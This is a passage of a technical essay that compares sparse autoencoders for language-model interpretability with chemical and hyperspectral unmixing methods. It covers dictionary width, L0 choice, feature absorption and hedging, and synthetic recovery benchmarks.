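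The neuron basis is also less sparse than an SAE code. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model, and its loss rose by 2.9 percent. Allowing the same rise in loss, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. SAEs on Gemma-2-2B use about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their latents on an input, although they describe a different part of the network and also lose some information.

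The network's arithmetic fixes its neurons, so they are identifiable without sparsity. But if thousands are active at once, an analyst still has to explain how they combine. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Neurons may be the right units for describing the computation but too small for describing a concept.

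### Stable answers from wrong constraints

The convex-hull restriction shows how a constraint can produce agreement without truth. *Archetypal SAE* introduced it because ordinary TopK SAEs, trained on DINOv2 activations with different random seeds, had an average matched cosine of only about 0.5. The method sets

$$D = WA, \qquad W \ge 0, \qquad \text{each row of } W \text{ sums to one}$$

where each row of $A$ is an activation and each row of $D$ is a dictionary direction, so that every direction is a weighted average of activations. It made the dictionaries about as stable as those of classical methods. A relaxed version lets directions leave the hull slightly and reconstructs the data as well as standard SAEs do.

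In the worked example, the same restriction excludes the true solution, even if the profiles may have any length. The true first profile has four times as much signal in the first channel as in the third, but no sample has a ratio above 13 to 7, and averaging samples can't raise it. The only non-negative solution that still fits uses the first and third samples as the profiles. Every run would find this solution and fit the data exactly, but the profiles would be 13 degrees off each time. A thousand new samples would lead to the same answer if the purest were again three quarters pure.

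The damage in a network may be smaller. Activations are always mixtures, but averaging over many inputs that share a feature preserves that feature, while the rest tends towards a common background that the analyst can subtract. Features that often occur together would remain mixed after averaging, so the error would mainly affect them. This is also an inference from the geometry. Besides stability, *Archetypal SAE* tests whether the dictionaries recover known classification directions and separate synthetic mixtures of images.

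Low agreement does not always mean that the data leave the answer undetermined. Nelson and colleagues measured a matched cosine of 0.84 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2, far above 0.5, and report that stability depends heavily on the training recipe. Part of the instability that *Archetypal SAE* aimed to reduce may therefore have come from how the SAEs were trained, although the two groups' dictionaries and data also differed.

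The same problem occurs in chemists' software. PMF2, an early program for positive matrix factorisation, enforces non-negativity with a penalty that grows as values approach zero. According to Paatero and colleagues, this tends to place its solution in the middle of the range of possible rotations. If the true profiles contain many zeros, the correct solution lies at an end of that range, and the program will keep returning a neat but wrong one from the middle. Murphy and colleagues recommend constraints for stabilising difficult PARAFAC models, but caution that they can hide problems that need a different fix. A wrongly chosen L0 can cause similar problems in SAEs.

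A wrong constraint sometimes shows up as disagreement between runs. In one of Nelson and colleagues' synthetic tests, where the true codes had both signs, non-negative SAEs agreed between runs with a cosine of only 0.61, and allowing negative values raised it to 0.94. When runs already agree, the analyst has to loosen the constraint to test it. PMF2's FPEAK setting does this by pushing the solution towards either end of the range of possible solutions, which gives a quick impression of the range's width. An SAE researcher could do much the same by relaxing the hull restriction in steps, or by allowing negative values, and recording how far each latent moves. If a latent moves a long way while the fit barely changes, its position depends more on the constraint than on the data.

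## Deciding how many components to extract

Kruskal's condition and the algebra of rotations both assume a known number of components, but an analyst with unlabelled mixtures has to choose it. How well a model fits is a poor guide to that choice. In the worked example, a single component with the profile (5, 4, 5) reproduces 94 percent of the sum of squares of the nine readings, although it is the sum of the two sources and lies 28 degrees from each. Two components fit perfectly, but so do three, because the third can be a copy of the first source that accounts for half of its amounts. Murphy and colleagues note that in real fluorescence data, surplus components often jointly describe one substance, mixed with noise.

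### Counting eigenvalues

Without noise, the number of components in the example is the number of non-zero eigenvalues of $X^TX$, where $X$ is the table of readings. There are two, 594 and 36, because the data vary in only two directions. Noise adds a little variation in every direction, so all the eigenvalues become positive and the analyst has to decide which are too large to be noise.

HySime, short for Hyperspectral Signal Identification by Minimum Error, starts by estimating the noise in each band from how badly the other bands predict it. Then it weighs two costs for each direction: leaving the direction out loses signal, and keeping it lets in noise. With $p_i$ for the total power along direction $i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ for the noise power, HySime keeps the direction if

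$$p_i - \sigma_i^2 > \sigma_i^2$$

HFC, named after Harsanyi, Farrand and Chang, computes the eigenvalues twice, once with the mean spectrum left in the data and once after subtracting it. Noise averages to zero, so subtracting the mean should not change the eigenvalue in a direction that contains only noise. A material contributes to the mean, so its eigenvalue should shrink. HFC then tests whether each difference is significant, at a false alarm rate the analyst sets.

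HySime clearly overestimated the number of components in the three smaller parts of an image of the DLR test field, a lawn where the German Aerospace Center laid out targets of known materials. The error grew as the parts got smaller. HFC did much better on these parts, but it probably overestimated on the full image, where HySime's estimate was plausible. HySime needs a large area to estimate noise. With few pixels, its regression probably fits some of the noise, so HySime underestimates the noise and counts too many directions as signal.

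Neither method can count the features of a neural network, because the number of eigenvalues can't exceed the number of dimensions. For example, three arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane produce only two eigenvalues. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the count couldn't exceed 2,304 however many features the layer stored, so it would measure how many dimensions the activations occupy, not how many features there are.

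### Core consistency

Chemists with three-way data have a different diagnostic. PARAFAC lets the concentrations of a component combine only with that component's own emission and excitation spectra. Core consistency checks this restriction by holding the fitted components fixed and allowing every other combination too, such as the concentrations of component 1 with the emission spectrum of component 2. Least squares gives each combination a weight $g_{def}$. If the model is right, the weight should be 1 when all three indices agree and 0 otherwise. With $t_{def}$ for these ideal values and $F$ for the number of components,

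$$\text{core consistency} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{d,e,f}(g_{def} - t_{def})^2}{F}\right)$$

With two components there are eight weights, six of which should be 0. If four of those six come out at 0.5 and the other weights are exact, the score is 50. If instead two of the six come out at 1.5, the score is −125. Because it can be negative, the score isn't a percentage. Analysts fit models with more and more components and choose the largest model before the score drops sharply from near 100.

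This rule works badly on natural water. Murphy and colleagues report that published models of dissolved organic matter with high core consistency tend to have only two to four components, often with odd spectra. Models with five or more very often have low or even negative scores, even where other evidence strongly suggests that they capture real chemistry. They conclude that the diagnostic may protect too much against overfitting and too little against underfitting. They suggest several causes, including substances that vary together, scattered light that is hard to remove, and the presence of many fluorescing substances at low levels, in which case there may be no clear-cut number of components.

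Food chemists ran into the same problem. In *Is core consistency a too conservative diagnostic?*, Halberg, Bevilacqua and Rinnan (2023) conclude that core consistency is too conservative for real, complex samples, and insist that analysts also check whether the spectra make chemical sense. Their 2024 paper, *Resampling as a Robust Measure of Model Complexity in PARAFAC Models*, extends the criticism to split-half analysis, which compares models of separate halves of the data. It finds that both diagnostics appear to underestimate the number of components, core consistency because components covary and split-half analysis because fits get stuck in local minima. Their alternative resamples the data, fits each model from several starting points and compares the resulting submodels.

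Core consistency doesn't apply to an SAE because an ordinary table of activations has no third direction. The advice to combine several diagnostics still applies, and SAE users have to choose two numbers instead of one.

### Width and L0

The width of an SAE is the number of latents in its dictionary. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats width as a setting the researcher chooses, distinct from the unknown number of features.

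 Researchers set the L0 either directly, as in a TopK SAE, or through the weight of the sparsity penalty.

The number of latents and the sparsity level are often set by convention. For example, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a study of robot control models, uses four latents per dimension and picks the penalty weight that brings the L0 closest to 50.

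Reconstruction error doesn't show where to stop widening a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The next table uses results from *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* for Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of about 20. Percentages of live latents, which fire at least once on the evaluation data, are converted to counts. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold, below which it stays at zero.

| Width | TopK error | TopK live latents | JumpReLU error | JumpReLU live latents |
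|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.11 | 4,090 | 3.34 | 2,500 |
| 16,384 | 2.63 | 16,200 | 2.95 | 6,700 |
| 65,536 | 2.35 | 59,200 | 2.69 | 14,400 |

The error keeps falling and the number of live latents keeps rising. Nominal width can also be a poor guide to how many latents a dictionary uses, since the widest JumpReLU dictionary uses fewer than the middle TopK one.

Scores on outside criteria do sometimes peak at an intermediate width. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares four widths on a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Agreement with clinically relevant parts of the patient record was best at 1,280 latents, with an AUROC of 0.756 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It fell to 0.700 at 2,560 latents, where 23.5 percent of the latents never fired. But a measure of faithfulness to the model's predictions peaked at 640 latents,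 so the best width depended on the criterion.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Suppose a narrow dictionary has one latent for dogs. A wider one may have latents for terriers, poodles and retrievers, but none for dogs in general. This is called feature splitting, and it is an error only if the analyst wanted the general concept. Spectral unmixing involves a similar choice between treating brick as one component and separating it into clay, sand and concrete. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows an established test for splitting that uses the first letters of words. A classifier detects a letter from the single best latent, then from that latent plus others. If the extra latents raise the F1 score by more than 0.03, the letter counts as split.

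Absorption is harder to notice. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to represent US cities but doesn't fire on New York or Detroit, where a latent for the specific city fires instead. Sparsity causes this. Suppose New York makes up a tenth of all mentions of US cities. If the general latent fires on every mention and a New York latent also fires on mentions of New York, each mention needs 1.1 latents on average. If the New York latent's direction already includes the general city direction, the general latent can stay off for New York, and the average drops to 1.0 with the same reconstruction.

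In the terms of the previous section, this is an elementary rotation: one direction absorbs another, and the amounts change to compensate. Here sparsity favours a wrong rotation, although it was supposed to single out the correct one. Anyone who used the general latent to find text about American cities would miss text about New York. *A is for Absorption* (2024), which introduced the problem, found that first-letter latents varied widely in precision and recall, and that none matched a simple supervised classifier. Tuning the SAE's settings reduced absorption but did not remove it.

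Hedging, in which a latent mixes correlated features, happens when a dictionary has too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with one latent on two perpendicular features. The second feature occurred only with the first, in a fifth of the inputs that contained the first. The latent should have learned only the first feature, but its direction also included the second, with a cosine about a quarter as large. This mixture lowers the squared error because an input with the first feature contains, on average, a fifth of the second. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second. With two latents, and features that were correlated but could each occur alone, the SAE learned both correctly.

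Widening the dictionary therefore reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both the enlarged SAE and an unchanged copy. If the old latents had blended in features that the new latents now represent, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents. The measure subtracts the shift expected along 64 random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but some remained even at 65,536.

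A chemist could run a similar test with PARAFAC by adding a component and checking which of the existing spectra change. The test only compares two models, so it doesn't require knowing the true number of components.

### What a wrong L0 does

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which assumes that no sufficiently low L0 is more correct than another. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. In their smallest experiment, five perpendicular features each occurred 40 percent of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each included part of the first feature, even though training started from the correct dictionary.

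A larger experiment used 50 correlated features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, feature mixing affected every latent. With an L0 of 18, it affected some latents, but many remained correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features had an error of 4.88. A researcher choosing between them on a plot of error against sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

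Their proof includes an example that is small enough to check by hand. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40 percent, both with strength 1, and only one latent may fire at a time. If latent 1 is exactly feature 1, it reconstructs the first group perfectly and misses feature 2 in the second, for an expected error of 0.4. If latent 1 points along 0.6 of feature 1 plus 0.4 of feature 2, the errors are 0.308 and 0.077, and the expected error falls to

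$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154$$

The example keeps latent 2 fixed on feature 2. If latent 2 can also change, an even better solution is for latent 1 to represent feature 1 and latent 2 to represent the sum of both features, which brings the error to zero. This solution is an example of absorption, so a low L0 can encourage either kind of mistake.

Whether L0 is lowered or raised during training also matters. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. An analyst who is unsure of the right L0 should therefore start with a high value and lower it during training.

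To find a suitable L0 without known features, they propose the average overlap between decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Here $h$ is the width and $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. If many latents include the same extra feature, their directions become more alike and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions would give about 0.017. If every latent also had a cosine of 0.2 with one shared feature, the average would rise to about 0.040, but with a cosine of 0.1 it would reach only 0.018. So $c_{\text{dec}}$ should rise clearly when mixing is severe but hardly change when it is mild.

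In the experiment with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. On both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near that point did best on a benchmark of over 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a classifier detects a labelled concept from a few latents. Most open SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries in the table above have an L0 of about 20.

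This is good evidence that very low L0 values do harm, but weaker evidence that 200 is the right L0. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above the bend, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so a single value may be too high for some latents and too low for others. *A is for Absorption* found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in one comparison and 50 to 100 in another. The best L0, like the best width, may depend on which concepts the analyst wants to detect.

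The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent, though some hedging remained. A researcher who changes the width therefore has to search for the best L0 again, which means training another series of SAEs. An automatic method that adjusts the L0 during training worked very well on the artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

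### Several numbers at once

A hierarchy lets the analyst keep several levels of detail instead of choosing one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this by training nested dictionaries together. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger set that includes them has to do so, and so on up to the full width:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m \right) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

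Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, and the last term keeps latents from dying. If the innermost dictionary has a latent for American cities but none for New York, the city latent has to fire on New York, or the inner reconstruction gets worse. This counteracts absorption. But the inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, so they hedge more, as Chanin and colleagues showed. Changing the weights of the levels improved the balance between absorption and hedging but eliminated neither. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

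Unmixing researchers have arrived at a similar objective. Garrett, Vishnu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies*, also add up the reconstruction errors of several levels, but they require the abundance of each endmember to equal the sum of the abundances of its parts:

$$a_{\text{parent}} = \sum a_{\text{children}}$$

BLUTH tries splitting each endmember in two, keeps the split that reduces the error most, and repeats this until it reaches a maximum number of endmembers that the analyst sets. For example, if a pixel is 60 percent vegetation and three quarters of that is tree, splitting vegetation into tree and grass gives 45 percent tree and 15 percent grass.

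Unmixing and Matryoshka SAEs combine the levels of their hierarchies differently. In unmixing, tree and grass replace vegetation at the next level, because keeping all three would count the same ground twice. A Matryoshka SAE adds the New York latent and the city latent in the same sum. A specific component that takes over from a general one is therefore correct in unmixing but a fault in an SAE. BLUTH also records which endmember came from which, whereas a Matryoshka SAE only orders its latents into levels. An SAE with explicit parents could use the unmixing rule for families of concepts that exclude one another, such as dog breeds, but the rule would be wrong for concepts that occur together.

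Garrett and colleagues' results suggest that a few extra components can help. When they extracted four endmembers from a laboratory scene with four labelled materials, shadows ended up in the moss endmember, and the endmember for sticks was a blend of sticks and moss. With six, moss and shadow separated. With eight, shadow and pebbles split further, while the abundances of the four matched endmembers barely changed.

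The main version of BLUTH missed four of the 36 endmembers across eight sets of labels, and one when it had two extra endmembers. This comparison favours larger models, because extra endmembers provide more chances of a match and the tally does not count surplus ones. Hierarchy alone doesn't explain BLUTH's success, since another hierarchical method missed 19, while a non-hierarchical method that selects its endmembers from actual pixels missed four.

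### Is there a true number?

Artificial data can have a correct number of components. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench with exactly 16,384 features and an L0 of 34, so any other count is an error. The DLR field comes close to having a correct number, because people chose the materials and laid them on fairly uniform grass. But even the laboratory scene needed a component for shadow, which isn't a material. The Jasper Ridge scene conventionally has four endmembers, but Garrett and colleagues found finer structure in it that the labels leave out. River water may contain a definite number of substances, but the number an instrument can separate depends on noise, the samples and how closely the substances vary together.

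It isn't clear that a network even has a definite number of features. If "dog" and "golden retriever" are both features, the count depends on how far down the hierarchy one goes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features of SynthSAEBench, packed into 768 dimensions, overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. This estimate compares overlap and doesn't count a real model's features, but it shows that a network's number of dimensions places no useful upper limit on its number of features.

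An analyst can still check which components persist when the number extracted changes. In the laboratory scene, the matched endmembers kept nearly the same abundances when the model grew from six endmembers to eight, which is better evidence for them than the choice of either number. The equivalent for an SAE would be to train at several widths and L0 values and record how far each latent's direction moves and which inputs it stops firing on. A change in direction would reveal hedging. Absorption can leave the general latent's direction unchanged, so the analyst would detect it from the missing inputs.

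## Testing recovery on synthetic mixtures

A component that still appears after a change in the model's size can be wrong. The most direct test is to mix known ingredients on a computer, give an algorithm only the mixtures, and compare its answer with the ingredients. Researchers in both fields rely on such tests because they rarely know the true answer for real data.

### Building a synthetic scene

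*Spectral Variability in Hyperspectral Data Unmixing* (Borsoi, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2020) describes three steps for making synthetic mixtures: generating abundances, generating spectra for each pixel, and mixing the spectra according to the abundances.

The simplest way to generate abundances is to draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives non-negative shares that sum to one and lets the researcher control how many pixels are nearly pure. Neighbouring pixels in a real landscape tend to be similar, so a more realistic method is to generate smooth random maps with some sharp edges. Researchers can also unmix a real image and use the estimated abundances as the true values for a synthetic image. Errors in the original unmixing don't invalidate the test, because the synthetic image is generated from exactly those estimates.

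For the spectra, a researcher could take one library spectrum per material and use it everywhere. But real grass varies with its water content, and real soil looks different under a low sun. Each pixel $n$ therefore gets its own endmember matrix:

$$x_n = E_n a_n + \text{noise}$$

Physical formulas can supply the variation. PROSPECT-D, a model of leaves, computes a spectrum from the amounts of chlorophyll, water and dry matter. For soil, Borsoi and colleagues use a simplified version of a formula by Bruce Hapke:

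$$y = \frac{\omega}{(1 + 2s\mu_1)(1 + 2s\mu_2)}, \qquad s = \sqrt{1-\omega}$$

Here $y$ is the reflectance in one band, and $\omega$ is the fraction of light that a single grain scatters instead of absorbing. On flat ground, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the cosines of the angles that the incoming and outgoing light make with vertical. With the sun and the sensor both overhead, a band with $\omega = 0.5$ has a reflectance of 0.086 and one with $\omega = 0.9$ has 0.338. If the sun moves to 60 degrees from vertical, these rise to 0.121 and 0.419, increases of 41 and 24 percent. A lower sun therefore changes the shape of the spectrum as well as its brightness, so a method that allows only for changes in brightness would miss part of the effect.

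After mixing the spectra and adding noise, the researcher can score the abundances, the endmembers and the reconstruction separately. Borsoi and colleagues did this for eight methods on a scene of vegetation, soil and water with 2,500 pixels and 198 bands. Compared with their baseline, which used one fixed spectrum per material, RUSAL had a 55 percent lower reconstruction error but only a 4 percent lower abundance error. BCM, a Bayesian method, had nearly twice the baseline's reconstruction error, yet its abundance error was 18 percent lower. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between the two errors is zero. Borsoi and colleagues explain that flexible models can fit the pixels very closely without improving the abundance estimates.

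The design of the scene also affected the ranking. The two methods that used a library extracted from the image had the lowest abundance errors, almost 40 percent below the baseline's. Borsoi and colleagues attribute the quality of that library to the many pure pixels in their artificial maps. They tuned the settings of several other methods on a second synthetic scene with known abundances, which an analyst with only a real image couldn't do.

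### The same-model trap

If a researcher generates data with the linear mixing model and then tests a method that assumes linear mixing, the method has to cope only with noise and its own search for a solution. A good score says nothing about how it handles a forest, where light bounces between leaves and soil. Bilinear models include the product terms that these bounces create:

$$x = \sum_i a_i e_i + \sum_{i<j} \gamma_{ij}\,(e_i \odot e_j) + n$$

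The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two spectra band by band. In the pixel of 60 percent soil and 40 percent tree, the reflectance in one band was 0.38. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the extra term adds 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.015. A linear method using only that band would estimate 52.5 percent soil instead of 60.

In *Hyperspectral Unmixing in Presence of Endmember Variability, Nonlinearity or Mismodelling Effects* (2015), Halimi, Honeine and Bioucas-Dias tested algorithms on images generated under several different assumptions. Each image had 10,000 pixels and 207 bands, with three library spectra as endmembers. The table shows root-mean-square abundance errors in percentage points, with a standard linear method in the first row and their own algorithms in the other three.

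| What the algorithm assumes | Non-linear image | Image with varying spectra | Image with unmodelled effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing, fixed spectra | 24.8 | 10.2 | 12.6 |
| Non-linear mixing | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Varying spectra | 16.6 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| A smooth residual of any origin | 6.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

Each of the three algorithms performed best on the image that matched its assumptions. Results from the non-linear image alone would have made the second algorithm look excellent, but on varying spectra it was hardly better than the linear method. The most general algorithm was never far behind on the other images, so it is the safest choice when an analyst doesn't know what kind of complication a scene contains.

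Halimi and colleagues divided the non-linear image into four regions. They generated one with the linear model, one with their own non-linear model and two with non-linear models from earlier papers, which made the test fairer than using their own model alone. Their non-linear algorithm had the lowest error overall. In the region generated with their own model, however, an older and much slower method was slightly more accurate, with an error of 6.3 points against 7.3.

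All the algorithms received the true endmembers, so the experiment tested only how well they estimated abundances. One method chose, for each pixel, the spectra from an enlarged library that best reconstructed it. On an image with linear mixing and a gradual change in brightness, this method had a lower reconstruction error than the standard linear method (0.023 against 0.036), but its abundance error was much higher (33.8 points against 7.8). The true abundances in that image were uniformly random, so guessing one third for every material would have given a smaller error of about 23.6 points.

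More endmembers also made the problem harder. When Halimi and colleagues doubled the number from three to six, the error of each of their algorithms rose by 64 to 84 percent, even on data generated with the mixing model that algorithm assumes. The gap between the number of endmembers in a hyperspectral scene and the number of features in an SAE's dictionary is much larger than this doubling.

Physical simulators avoid this problem because they don't use the unmixing equation. A ray-tracing program follows light from the sun through a virtual landscape of leaves and soil to the sensor. The researcher knows what the landscape contains, but the simulated physics determines how the spectra mix. Borsoi and colleagues cite experiments in which such simulations agreed very closely with measurements taken on the ground. They also note that the field has no agreed procedure for generating realistic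 synthetic data, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Synthetic tests of SAEs used to be small, often with fewer than ten features or about twice as many features as dimensions. Outside language models, *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2025) uses simulated data to study how well SAEs extract known generative variables from models of gene expression.

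Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, chose a more crowded design, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength, usually close to 1. In the first version, every feature is active with probability 0.00625, which makes 20 active features on average. In the second version, the probabilities range from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, again with about 20 active on average. All features are independent of each other.

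Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the true number of features and the number active per input, the two quantities discussed in the previous section. They then compared each true feature with its most similar latent.

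With equal probabilities, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. The other three types explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a random dictionary, the nearest latent would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.35, so the 0.8 threshold is far above chance.

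Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit left training less room to find alternative solutions. The number of active features in this design varies from input to input, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK can follow that variation, while TopK uses exactly 20 latents every time. TopK's better result therefore can't come from a closer match to the data, which suggests that the other SAEs failed because of how training searched for a solution.

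With uneven probabilities, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. In this design, the most frequent 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all activations, and the most frequent 43 percent account for almost 99 percent. An SAE can therefore miss most features and still represent most of what happens in the data. That may be acceptable for compressing activations, but a researcher looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour would be looking for features that the SAE missed.

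Recovering a direction also doesn't guarantee that the latent activates on the right inputs. Suppose an SAE has learned all 3,200 directions perfectly and measures each feature by a single dot product, as a standard encoder does. With 20 features active, the other active features typically disturb each active feature's reading by about 44 percent of its strength. The readings of the 3,180 inactive features scatter around zero by a similar amount, and dozens of them will exceed 1 by chance. If the SAE then keeps the 20 largest readings, only about a third will belong to features that are present. Korznikov and colleagues don't report these figures, which are calculated from the design, but they show why a near-perfect score for directions needs a separate score for activations. Unmixing researchers score endmembers and abundances separately for the same reason.

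### SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has more features than Korznikov and colleagues' design but also far more dimensions. It adds correlations and a hierarchy, since both cause known problems in SAEs. Its generator works as follows:

1. Draw 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions and adjust them for 100 steps to reduce their overlap.
2. Give each feature a firing rate between 0.4 and 0.0005. The rate falls with the square root of the feature's rank, so a few features are common and most are rare.
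3. For every sample, draw one number per feature from a standard normal distribution, with slight correlations between features. Switch a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. The threshold is about 0.25 for the most frequent feature and 3.29 for the rarest.
4. Draw a strength for each active feature, with an average between 4 and 5.
5. Apply the hierarchy. It consists of 128 trees with four branches at each node and contains 10,880 of the features. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of a parent can be active at a time. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
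6. Add up the active directions, weighted by their strengths, and add a fixed offset.

The hierarchy would make child features too rare without a correction. If a child should be active on 1 percent of samples and its parent is active on 10 percent, the generator first switches the child on in 10 percent of samples. The parent is also active in about a tenth of those, which gives the intended 1 percent. A second correction makes up for losses to competing siblings.

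The correlations in step 3 are weak. With the benchmark's settings, the normal variables underlying two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that changing the strength of these correlations had only modest effects, and they suspect that overlap and hierarchy matter more.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because they expect SAEs on language models to also be narrower than the true feature set. This makes it impossible to recover all the features perfectly and encourages hedging. They regard that as part of the problem, which a good SAE should solve by learning 4,096 features cleanly instead of blending 16,384. They scored the learned directions by matching them one-to-one with the true features, and also tested how well each latent detects its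 most similar feature.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best matched cosine scores and were the best detectors, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but scored poorly on both measures of recovery. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly and fell between these extremes. In a version of the benchmark with deeper trees, SAEs with a plain L1 penalty did poorly on all three measures. For every type, a higher L0 let latents catch more occurrences of their features but also caused more false alarms.

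Logistic regression classifiers, trained with the true labels for the 4,096 most frequent features, did better than the SAEs, reaching an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison isn't exact, since the classifiers had labels and individually tuned thresholds, and an SAE's latents may match a different set of features. But it shows that a simple linear detector can find these features in the activations, and the SAEs do not make full use of that information.

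### Why matching pursuit reconstructs so well

At each step $t$, a matching-pursuit SAE takes the latent $w$ with the largest dot product with the remainder $r_t$ and subtracts that latent's contribution:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (w \cdot r_t)\, w$$

Each new latent therefore fits whatever the earlier ones left over. If the first latents are slightly wrong, later ones can reduce the reconstruction error even if they represent features that aren't present.

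Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other SAEs but rose for matching pursuit, even though both measures of matching pursuit's recovery fell. They conclude that matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps to improve its reconstruction.

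By a rough calculation, the closest of 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.23 with any given vector. Subtracting the component along that direction removes about 5 percent of the vector's squared length, even though the direction has nothing to do with how the vector arose. In 1,536 dimensions, the best cosine is about 0.10 and the reduction is only 1 percent. When directions greatly outnumber dimensions, repeating the step 25 times can remove much of the error without identifying any of the vector's true components.

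This may also explain why matching pursuit had the best fit on GPT-2 but the least agreement between training runs. If many wrong combinations reconstruct the data well, different runs can easily arrive at different ones. The same problem occurred in Halimi and colleagues' experiment, where the method that picked spectra by reconstruction error estimated abundances less accurately than a blind guess.

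When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's activation strength more variable, every type of SAE found the directions more accurately but became worse at detecting when features were active. Strong activations make a direction easier to learn, but weak ones are easy to confuse with interference from other features.

### Two results for Matryoshka SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench. The recovery score in this table is the average cosine similarity between features and their nearest matches.

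| SAE type | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

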